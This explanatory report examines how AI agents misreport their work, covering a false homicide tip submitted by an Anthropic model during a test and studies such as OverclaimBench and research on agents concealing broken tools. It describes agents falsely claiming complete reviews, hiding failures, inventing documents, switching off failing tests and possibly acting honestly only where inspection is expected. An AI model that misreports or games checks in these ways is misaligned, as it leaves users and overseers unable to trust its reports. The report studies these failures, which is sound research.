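The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

The "I" in the tip is an invented witness, and the claim is about a street in Philadelphia, so the tip is not a false account of the model's own experience running the test. If the model had then told Anthropic that it had submitted a sample tip to a police form, that report would have been true even though the tip was false. Telling Anthropic that it had left the form alone would have been a misreport, and a separate error from the tip.

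The tip was harder for the police to check than a birth year would be, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank. But it didn't make the model's other work harder to check, and Anthropic found the tip by reviewing its own test records.

Some inventions fall between hallucination and misreporting. In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, agents sent promotional emails with fictional testimonials and made-up engagement numbers, and Claude Opus insisted that many teachers were already using the product as a daily warm-up. That claim reads like a hallucination because it is about teachers, but it is also about how well the agents' own project was going. An owner who relied on the made-up numbers would have no reason to ask why nobody was using the product.

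### Why sources do not settle the matter

The usual remedy for hallucination is to give the model sources, either through a search tool or by placing documents in its context (the text it can draw on as it writes). This helps when the model lacks the information it needs. When OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's with browsing restricted, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also hallucinated more. With a search tool, a model would have less need to guess or refuse.

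An agent writing its report usually has the relevant source already, which Smyth and colleagues treat as the main difference from hallucination. The results of its tool calls enter its context as it works, so if two tests failed, the failures are normally part of the text from which it produces "all tests passed". Giving the agent the log again would therefore add no new information.

A model can also fail to act on evidence in its context. Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests, and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The murder tip shows a milder version of the same fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in PhillyVoice that the page described no suspect, so there was no description for anyone to match.

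Sometimes, though, the agent has lost the evidence. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, note that the software around a model may summarise or drop a failed result before the model writes its final message. The model may then faithfully report a mistaken judgment. Putting the missing result back would help, much as a source helps a model that has forgotten a date.

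### Is a false report a lie?

Mowshowitz calls o3 "a lying liar" without hesitation. The best evidence of lying among the examples he collected comes from a user who gave o3 a hard puzzle. The user reported that o3, in its reasoning (the text a model produces before its answer), proposed making up an answer to satisfy the user. Most of the other examples are only false statements, with no evidence of what caused them.

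Marcus calls this confabulation because he thinks the models have no intentions. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post takes an intermediate position. He argues that when o3 tells him it spent a weekend reading something, it has nothing to gain, and the claim is too absurd to fool anyone. A person given the same task might say it truthfully, so he thinks the model is improvising plausible human behaviour. He is less sure about the laptop claim that Transluce reported, since a user who believed it might have been more satisfied with the answer.

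Some people go further and say that a language model asserts nothing at all. Another commenter describes a chat as a transcript with two characters, a user and an assistant, in which the model continues the assistant's lines. On a common philosophical account, asserting something means putting it forward as true and taking responsibility for it. When a model writes that the tests passed, nobody has asserted it on this view, just as an actor who shouts "fire" on stage hasn't asserted that there is a fire.

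Xiao and colleagues try to make the question testable. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgment at the time, in a situation that requires faithful reporting. In their notation, $F(x)=1$ means that the task $x$ requires faithful reporting, and $S$ is 1 if a statement is affirmed and 0 if it is denied. An honesty bug exists when $F(x)=1$ and, for at least one statement $p$,

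$$S(j_p,p) \neq S(y,p)$$

where $j_p$ is the model's judgment about $p$ when it makes its final claim and $y$ is its output. They look for the judgment in the original reasoning text. In their example, the log records a failed test, the reasoning notes that "the suite did not pass", and the agent then claims that all tests passed.

Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming needs no judgment, only a claim that the agent's own records contradict. Misreport, as defined earlier, also covers omissions. The two approaches sort cases differently:

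| Case | Misreport? | Honesty bug? |
|---|---|---|
| The log and the reasoning both record a failed test, and the agent claims that all tests passed | Yes | Yes |
| The log and the claim are the same, but the reasoning is unavailable | Yes | Inconclusive |
| The software dropped the failed result, and the agent sincerely claims that all tests passed | Yes | No |
| The agent switches off a failing test and doesn't mention it | Yes | No, because the definition excludes omissions |
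| The agent judges that a test failed but claims that it passed, and it did pass | No | Yes |
| The agent cites a non-existent paper that it judges to be real | No, this is a hallucination | No |

The belief-based definition helps developers locate the fault. If the agent's judgment was wrong, they may need to fix how the software handles context. If the agent judged correctly but claimed otherwise, the fault is probably in the reporting itself. But evidence of what the agent judged is often missing. Some companies provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, which Xiao and colleagues don't accept as direct evidence, and even the original text may omit what mattered. Follow-up questions can help, but the agent's judgment may have changed by the time it answers.

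The objection to delegation does not depend on settling these questions. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on full runs out of petrol even though the gauge asserts nothing. Honesty in the belief-based sense would not be enough to answer the objection. Anthropic researchers imagine a "truth serum" that makes a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. An agent given this serum could still report that a test passed if its software had dropped the failed result.

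Intentional misreporting would be harder to check. If false reports come from carelessness, a user can inspect a random sample of the work and get a fair idea of the rest. A system that meant to hide its failures could behave well wherever it expected inspection, so the sample would mislead. It would also have a reason to deny the failure when asked and to interfere with the log. So it matters which of OpenAI's two explanations for the missing safety monitor is right. The agent's own account can't settle this, for the same reason that the Replit "confession" couldn't establish that the agent had panicked. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's October report, the company also concludes that its own models' explanations of their actions do not reliably establish their motives.

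### One process behind both errors

There is a good case that misreporting is just hallucination about the agent's own actions. A language model produces a birth year and "all tests passed" by the same process, choosing words that fit the text so far, and has no separate step that copies results from the log into the report. Lior explains the Philadelphia tip by saying that the model wrote what a tip typically sounds like, without regard for its truth. An agent at the end of a coding job might likewise write what a final message typically sounds like, which is a report that the work is done, because people who write such messages have usually finished the work.

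OpenAI's experiments with confessions also blur the line. The company trained a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had broken the rules. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, across five hallucination tests, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9%. So it owned up to about 93% of its hallucinations. It would be too simple, then, to say that a hallucinating model lacks the evidence against its statement while a misreporting agent has it. (The model also confessed to hallucinations it hadn't produced in 11% of cases, roughly a fifth of those where it had invented nothing, so an admission isn't proof either.)

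Hallucination and misreporting probably do share a process, which matters to anyone trying to fix the models. But misreporting is harder for the person who delegates to catch, because they can look up a politician's birth year but may have no reason to recheck a test that supposedly passed. The honest alternatives differ too. A model that doesn't know a date can decline to answer, as the Claude models often did in OpenAI's comparison, and a developer can reduce hallucinations by encouraging that. An agent that skipped half the files has to admit that it didn't do what the user asked, and a model could learn to say "I don't know" about dates without becoming any more likely to admit such a failure.

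## How often do agents misreport their work?

An agent that skips files in a review can admit it, not mention it, or claim to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to count how often agents do each. Other researchers have counted misreports on impossible tasks, in real coding sessions, in users' complaints and in agent-written scientific papers. Their figures range from about 2% to more than 95%, mostly because they count different things.

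### Skipped files in OverclaimBench

Each OverclaimBench task consists of a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief. Three folders contain code: a billing service to check for security risks, a set of infrastructure configuration files, and a payments service that may or may not be ready for release. Another contains 240 mathematical proofs to vet before sign-off, and the last contains a software team's backlog of 519 documents, which the agent has to use to plan the team's next stretch of work. The request also asks the agent to say how it scoped its review, which gives an agent that stopped early an obvious place to admit it. The request doesn't urge the agent to cheat or conceal anything. Every folder fits within the context of every proprietary model in the test, so those models didn't skip files for lack of room.

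Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' coding tools, and the four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, the researchers searched each log for text from each file. A file counted as touched if the agent or a subagent had received at least one line that appears in no other file in the folder. The line could come from opening the file, running a search or using a bulk command, but seeing the file's name was not enough. This rule is generous, since one line of a long file satisfies it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

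Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the report from each of those 774 runs with the list of untouched files. It judged that 409 reports (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review, 213 (27.5%) didn't mention the untouched files, and 152 (19.6%) disclosed them. Smyth's team counts both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, which gives the headline figure of 80.4%. When the team collected eight verdicts from the judge on each run, all eight agreed for 91% of runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or only left something out, so the total is more reliable than the split between those two categories.

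Some of the overclaims were large. In one run Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. Omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had not opened 85 of them. In another run, on the same 240 proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

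Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but they did so in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed complete coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, so a test that counted only false statements would have ranked it the most honest. But in another 66% of its incomplete reviews, it did not mention the gap.

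The skipped files mattered because some of them contained defects that the researchers had planted, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off and a backup job that reported success while failing. Each folder held between one and four. In runs with a false claim of complete coverage, agents missed 720 of the 1,237 defects they could have reported, or 58.2%. In runs that touched every file, they missed 342 of 1,055, or 32.4%. (These are shares of defects and not of runs, so a run on a folder with four defects counts four times.)

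That comparison pools five tasks of unequal difficulty, which could inflate or shrink the difference between 58.2% and 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the defects, more than those that overclaimed, but this seems to be mainly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where defects were hard to detect. The link between reading the relevant lines and finding a defect is much better supported. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

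OverclaimBench counts a file as covered if the agent saw any part of it, so it also misses some overclaims. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after receiving 57% of their text, which OverclaimBench doesn't count as misleading. The agent did find all three planted defects.

In a further 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, Smyth and colleagues found that, in both families, more capable models that had read only part of the folder were about as likely to hide the gap as less capable ones. Because each family was represented by three closely related models, the result is weak evidence about what would happen over several years of improvement. But it suggests that choosing the best model in a company's current range will not lead to a more candid report.

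The researchers ran those 1,200 runs mainly to test subagents, requiring them in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. Subagents made the reviews more thorough. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so a user would be less likely to hear about a gap when there was one. By these figures, the total number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183.

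The 80.4% comes from demanding tasks. Smyth's team enlarged the folders and scattered the evidence for each defect across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably elicit the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all work by agents, and fixing one bug in one file is very different from reading 519 documents. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, although Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the true rates on work like this would be higher.

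### Tasks that agents could not do

OverclaimBench's tasks are long but feasible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when something blocks them. They placed an obstacle in each of 200 tasks from fields such as medicine, law and economics, and gave the tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In some tasks the file-reading tool was broken. In others the tool worked, but the file lacked the information needed to answer the question. Some tasks had an unreadable file and, in the same folder, a readable decoy with a similar name. In the rest, the agent was told to find and download a document and then do a second job, but it had no download tool, and in some of these tasks the document didn't exist.

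They define the behaviour they are looking for with a function $\Phi$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A case counts when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $R_f$ is the agent's final report and $\tau$ is the full record of what it did. Because $\Phi$ takes only two values, the inequality holds only if the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure, which is to say a hidden failure. They call this "agentic upward deception", after employees who keep bad news from their bosses, but the formula doesn't require an intention to deceive.

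When the reading tool was broken, Kimi-k2 did not report the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did best, but still concealed it in 27.5%. The rates of concealment were higher when the file opened but didn't contain the answer, probably because a broken tool returns an error message and an irrelevant document doesn't. Agents seem to admit failures more often when the failures are obvious, although most did badly even with the broken tool.

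With the decoy file, GLM-4.5 answered from it without saying so in 90% of cases, while Llama 3.1 405B rarely did. Most agents also concealed the failed downloads, and in a significant proportion of cases they wrote an invented document to disk in place of the real one. Guo and colleagues used a lenient standard here, counting an agent as honest if it told the user that the content was simulated or if the file itself hinted at this.

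These percentages are shares of impossible tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent meets a broken tool or a missing file in ordinary use. Each obstacle was also tested on fairly few tasks. If the 200 tasks are spread evenly over the five kinds of obstacle, each model faced 40 of each kind, and one task moves a rate by 2.5 percentage points. Some tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which leaves an agent little room to explain that it couldn't open the file. The researchers kept such formats because real users impose them too. They found that strict formats and multi-step jobs made concealment much more frequent. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own. The models are also older than those in OverclaimBench, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

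Laksh Advani's 2026 workshop study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tests agents on two existing benchmarks without planting obstacles. Agents serve simulated customers in tau2-bench and operate simulated apps in AppWorld. On both, a program can check whether the agent produced the right result. Advani compared the outcome of that check with what the agent claimed, either in its closing statement or in a status field that it filled in. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents' claims of completion often do not match the actual state of the system.

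An automatic check of the result leaves little room to dispute whether the task failed, but it can expose only false claims about whether the task as a whole succeeded. Yang's team points out that an agent can succeed at a task and still misdescribe what it observed, what it produced or why something happened. OverclaimBench's judge instead checks whether the agent read what it claimed to have read, so an agent that reads carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion passes.

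### Reports from real coding work

Benchmarks don't show how agents behave when a developer gives them an ordinary job. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where they could. They excluded material that wasn't a report of work or that they couldn't classify, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it identifiably went beyond what the log established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

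By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%, contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The 37% of sessions with an unfaithful report include some in which the agent's work succeeded but its description was slightly wrong. In one, the agent said a working list had "infinite scroll", but the page loaded more entries when the user pressed a button. Reports also contain many claims, so each report has several chances to go wrong. A nearly complete subset of 409 reports contained 2,356 claims that the researchers could settle, or almost six per report. The counts above imply at least 319 unfaithful claims, or very roughly one in seven.

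*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a rate of about 2%, which is consistent with this because it counts only severe misrepresentations of success, while Yang's team counted any wrong detail in a report.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang's team sorted 339 claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. The claims came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported.

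| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Unfinished work presented as complete (110); behaviour promised under a condition that the code doesn't handle (71); a partial result treated as proof that a feature works (56) | The agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and said it should start normally; it hung on the user's next attempt |
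| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Check results (21); actions taken (13); quantities (11) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items; there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unproven causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) | The agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on an older version |

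The category totals add up to more than 339 because some claims belong in two categories. In the table, "unfaithful" is a slightly wider term than "misreport". An incorrect rule about how a tool behaves is closer to a hallucination, although Yang's team counted it only where the agent offered it as part of a finding about its task. Only a small share of the claims involved actions the agent had invented outright. More often the agent had done some real work and claimed too much for it.

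In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The contributor had made the changes in a fork, a personal copy of the project's repository, and the pull request tracked one branch, or line of work, in that fork.

The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed. It then pushed the result (uploaded it to an online repository) and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's fork, so the pull request hadn't changed.

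The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again with the branch name it expected, but the pull request still didn't change. It discovered only then that it had been using the wrong repository. It connected to the contributor's fork, pushed the merged changes there and confirmed that the pull request now contained them and was ready to merge.

A suspicious developer could have rerun the 225 tests after the first report and seen them all pass, and the log would have shown a successful push. Both results were real, but neither established that the pull request had changed. The only false word in the report was "Done", and checking the pull request was the quickest way to find that out. Yang's team classes the case as unfinished work presented as complete.

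The eleven subtypes describe misreports that somebody caught and the agent then conceded. A subtype that users seldom notice would look rare in this set even if it were common. The researchers also left out 56 claims because the records didn't show whether they were true, so the set favours well-documented problems.

The 37.24% figure doesn't depend on user complaints, since the researchers read those reports whether or not a user had objected, but it has other limits. SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs, so it leaves out private company code and probably over-represents enthusiasts. Abandoned sessions may have left no log. Unsettled claims don't count as unfaithful, but the reports that contain them stay in the denominator, which lowers the percentage. Yang and colleagues therefore say the figure describes only their 435 reports and isn't an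 estimate for the whole collection.

### What users notice and post

Mittal and colleagues also tried to estimate how often agents misreport their work from developers' own experience, in two ways. They began with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI models and agents, published between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

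In 679 complaints (10.3%), the agent misreported its actions. This was the fourth most common complaint, after agents running on without making progress, ignoring an instruction and departing from an agreed plan. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. Including false statements about the system, the agent's tools and its sources raises the share to 17.3%.

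The 10.3% is a share of complaints about conduct. Mittal's team left out cases where an agent couldn't solve a problem, so the percentage would have been smaller if they had counted every kind of failure. The 679 complaints are about 0.4% of all 163,487 posts. Neither percentage measures the chance that an agent will misreport its next task, for the same reason that the complaints from X don't. The language model also missed about a third of the complaints that human readers identified in a validation sample, because the researchers had set it to avoid false alarms.

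The researchers say they used Reddit to find the range of possible failures, not to measure how common each one is. In their study of 73 users, participants rated the scenarios and said whether they had met each kind of failure themselves. The ranking of the 23 categories on Reddit had almost no relation to the share of users who had experienced them (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants' memories were also a poor guide. Only about half could describe a specific failure when asked to recall one. Nobody brought up excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 participants who rated it had experienced it.

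Like the complaints on X, a survey misses failures that nobody discovered, and participants placed false accounts of an agent's actions among the hard-to-notice failures. Across all the categories, the easier a failure was to notice, the more people said they had experienced it. This is probably partly because familiarity makes a failure seem easier to spot, but it is also what one would expect if many hard-to-notice failures go undetected. The survey is also too small to give a precise rate, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

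### Papers written by research agents

The highest rates outside impossible tasks come from agents that run experiments and write papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases. An invalidated result is not necessarily fabricated, since it may be a real result from a badly run experiment.

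Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined a newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent scientific papers. A language model then audited the results for integrity. To pass, a paper had to meet every integrity criterion that applied to it. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed, so 84% failed. Across all the papers, agents failed 469 of the 2,376 criteria applied, or about 20%.

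The typical failure was a mismatch between the paper and the work the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Agents failed criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as writing the desired results directly into the code, about 1% of the time.

The researchers then traced individual numbers by hand. They found the right source for 158 of 211 reported results from 18 papers. Another 47 numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different model or a single run that the paper presented as an average. The other six had no source. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, and they conclude that misattribution is the main problem in this benchmark.

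The 81% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. When the researchers deliberately altered a reported value, the wrong value still matched something in the agent's files 88% of the time, because the files contain so many numbers. An agent that made up a number would therefore often appear to have copied it from the wrong place, though either way the number is a misreport to the paper's reader. Some of the examples are clearly mix-ups, such as a standard deviation given in place of an error. Another is a multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

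The pass rate depends heavily on the auditor as well. When Alfaqeeh's team had an Anthropic model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. OpenAI's agents did much better than the others under both auditors. One OpenAI agent passed the original audit on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none, so an average over all nine describes hardly any of them.

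### Why the figures differ so widely

| Source | Work examined | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Long file reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Impossible tasks with a broken reading tool | No mention of the failure | Tasks of this kind, per model | 27.5% to 97.5% |
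| Yang and colleagues | Real coding sessions | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Real coding sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | 8,600 sessions | About 2% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Reddit posts | The agent misstated its own actions | 6,623 complaints | 10.3% |
| MLR-Bench | Machine-learning research | Fabricated or invalidated results | Cases inspected | About 80% |
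| *Into the Unknown* | Scientific papers | Any failed integrity criterion | 135 papers | 84% |

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from the choice of denominator. OverclaimBench yields three percentages from the same 1,140 runs. Agents misled in 622 runs, which is 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all reviews. In 152 runs, the report admitted a gap. The other 988 reports gave no warning of a skipped file, and 63% of them were misleading. The 63% figure is the most relevant to a user deciding whether to check a report that contains no warning.

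The 80.4% is a non-disclosure rate, the share of failed or incomplete tasks that the agent doesn't disclose as such. Multiplying it by the error rate gives the share of all tasks that become hidden failures. In OverclaimBench that is 67.9% of 80.4%, or 54.6%. An agent with the same non-disclosure rate would produce far fewer hidden failures on work that it usually finishes. The better of the two made-up agents described earlier failed 5 tasks in 100 and admitted one, so it also hid 80% of its failures, but only 4% of its tasks were hidden failures. A rate of 80% on hard reviews and a rate of 2% in everyday coding could therefore come from the same agent.

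The rates also differ partly because the studies define misreporting differently. Mittal's 10.3% covers only false accounts of what the agent did. Smyth's team includes silence, which adds 27.5 percentage points to their result. Yang's team includes claims that go beyond the evidence, some of which may turn out to be true. "Misreported its work" can therefore mean an invented test run, a failure to mention something or an unproven guess about a bug.

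The researchers also chose their tasks for different reasons. Guo's team put an obstacle in every task to see how agents would respond, and Smyth's team made their folders large enough to induce agents to skip files. Such tests can show that agents conceal failures in some conditions, but not how often users meet those conditions. The random sample of coding sessions is better for estimating that frequency, though it covers one kind of work and one self-selected group of developers.

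There is still no figure for the share of success reports on ordinary tasks that conceal a failure the user would care about. Yang and colleagues come closest with 37.24%, but that percentage counts a list without infinite scroll the same as a serious failure, such as the pull request that never changed.

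## Why might a lower error rate not answer the objection?

The chance that a reported success is actually a failure depends on both the agent's error rate and how often it fails to disclose its errors. A developer may lower one of these rates without changing the other.

### The chance that a reported success is false

Let $f$ be the error rate and $d$ the non-disclosure rate, and assume that the agent never reports a successful task as failed. A share $1-f$ of its tasks succeed, and it reports all of them as successes. A share $f$ fail. It hides a fraction $d$ of those, so $fd$ of all tasks are hidden failures, and it admits the remaining $f(1-d)$. The user therefore receives a report of success on a share $fd + 1 - f$ of the tasks, and the chance that any one of these reports is false is

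$$q = \frac{fd}{fd + 1 - f}$$

Suppose three invented agents each do 1,000 tasks.

| Agent | $f$ | $d$ | Admitted failures | Hidden failures | Reports of success | $q$ | $1/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% | 41 |
| B | 5% | 80% | 10 | 40 | 990 | 4.0% | 25 |
| C | 1% | 80% | 2 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% | 125 |

Agent B makes a quarter as many errors as agent A but leaves twice as many hidden failures. Anyone who looked only at error rates would pick B and be misled more often.

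B may still be the better choice. Suppose the user loses one hour to an admitted failure, the time it takes to get the job done some other way, and $H$ hours to a hidden one. Over a thousand tasks, the user then loses $180 + 20H$ hours with agent A and $10 + 40H$ hours with agent B, so A is better only if $H$ is more than 8.5. $H$ is probably lower than that for a mistake in a draft newsletter and far higher for a double charge that runs for a month.

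A lower error rate does limit how often reports of success are false. Since $d$ can't exceed 100%, $q$ can never exceed $f$. Even if agent C hid all its failures, only 1% of its reports of success would be false. A user who knows the error rate for a kind of task therefore knows the largest share of success reports that could be false, on average. Developers can also lower $q$ by reducing $d$. Agent B would match agent C's 0.8% without making any fewer errors if it hid about 15% of its failures instead of 80%.

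### When checking every report pays

Say a check costs $c$ and a hidden failure that nobody catches does harm $H$, in the same units. Checking one report of success costs $c$ and prevents harm of $qH$ on average, so it pays when

$$H > \frac{c}{q}$$

For agent A, checking every reported success is therefore worthwhile once a hidden failure would waste about 41 times as much time as a check takes. The multiple is 25 for B and 125 for C. If a check takes five minutes, the thresholds are roughly three and a half hours for A, two hours for B and ten and a half hours for C.

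*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same rule to an AI reviewer that checks a financial brief. In the experiment, a missed error counts as 600 minutes and a check of every line counts as 27, so full checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. At that threshold, none of the three agents above would need a full check. The reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common, but not in the pattern the paper's model predicts, so a checker may not follow even a sensible threshold.

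Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second gave better signs of which work needed review.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the failure in time, but a check can come too late or miss the failure. Reading the Replit agent's log after the agent had wiped the database would have confirmed the loss without preventing it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. If a check finds a share $s$ of hidden failures, the threshold becomes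 $c/(sq)$. At the physicians' detection rate, agent C's threshold rises from 125 to between 375 and 500, and a user who checks still misses most of the failures.

With those caveats, a lower error rate does answer the objection where the harm is bounded. In an office where a false report can waste at most an eight-hour day and a check takes ten minutes, checking every report saves time only if more than 1 in 48 is false. Checking them all therefore makes sense with agent B but wastes time with agent C. The user of agent C still doesn't know which 8 of the 998 reports are false, but doesn't need to.

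Where the harm is very large, the same improvement changes little. If an unnoticed failure costs 10,000 times as much as a check, as a corrupted payroll might, the user needs to check every report from all three agents. With $d$ at 80%, the user could stop checking only once the agent failed fewer than about one task in 8,000. That is an accuracy of about 99.99%, which is in the range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect high-stakes unsupervised work to need. No agent in the studies described so far comes close to that accuracy on demanding tasks.

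### Does honest reporting improve along with accuracy?

The comparison of agents B and C assumes that $d$ stays at 80% while $f$ falls. OverclaimBench provides weak support for this, since in each of two model families the more capable models were about as likely to hide a gap as the less capable ones. Data from real use over time would be better evidence.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About 12,200 sessions used an agent built into a code editor, and the other 8,300 or so used one run from the command line, where developers tend to hand over broader jobs. The collection includes 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, which Yang's team also sampled.

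Tang's team looked for episodes in which the developer visibly objected to or had to correct something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, then discarded those that the quoted evidence didn't support, which left 16,118. Human experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

Developers objected most often because the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38.3% of episodes) or had misread what they wanted (27.0%). Inaccurate self-reporting came next at 22.6%, ahead of faulty code at 17.8%. An episode could belong to more than one category. There were about 3,640 cases of inaccurate self-reporting, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions. In one, a developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item, and the agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer's next message was an error caused by a missing database column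 that the feature needed.

In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and in only 11 was the damage to the system hard to reverse. But just 9.3% of the records show how the episode was resolved. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back, and in 3.0% it corrected itself unprompted. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low damage figures depend on developers who review the work as it happens, and they doubt that this will last as agents take on longer jobs in the background.

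The team also found that episodes per user message fell by 0.000264 a day from February 2025 to April 2026 on a straight-line fit, or about 0.12 over the fifteen months. That is a steep fall, since the average was 0.132 episodes per message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Over the same months, inaccurate self-reporting and violations of instructions grew as a share of all episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work shrank.

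Agents may be getting better at the work without getting worse at describing it, because false reports can make up a growing share of episodes even as they become less frequent. Suppose 100 messages used to produce 20 episodes, 4 of them false reports, and now produce 10 episodes, 3 of them false reports. The share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the developer sees fewer false reports than before. With the total halved, the share would have had to double for false reports to stay as common. Tang and colleagues report the shares and the trend in the overall rate, but not the rate of inaccurate self-reporting per message or per session over time, so we can't tell from the paper whether false reports became more or less common.

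The growth in share also partly reflects a shift towards command-line sessions, which are concentrated in the later months. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.7% of episodes in those sessions and 20.4% in editors, so the combined share would have risen even if nothing had changed in either setting. Within each setting the share rose, but neither rise was statistically significant. The same shift explains part of the fall in the overall rate, because command-line sessions produce fewer episodes per message.

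This share also differs from $d$. It is the proportion of developers' objections that concern a false report, and many of the other objections are about scope or style and involve no failed task. Like the complaints on X, Tang's data leaves out misreports that nobody noticed, all of which count towards $d$. The study provides no evidence that reporting is improving faster than coding. This finding is modest, but it gives no reason to expect $d$ to fall by itself.

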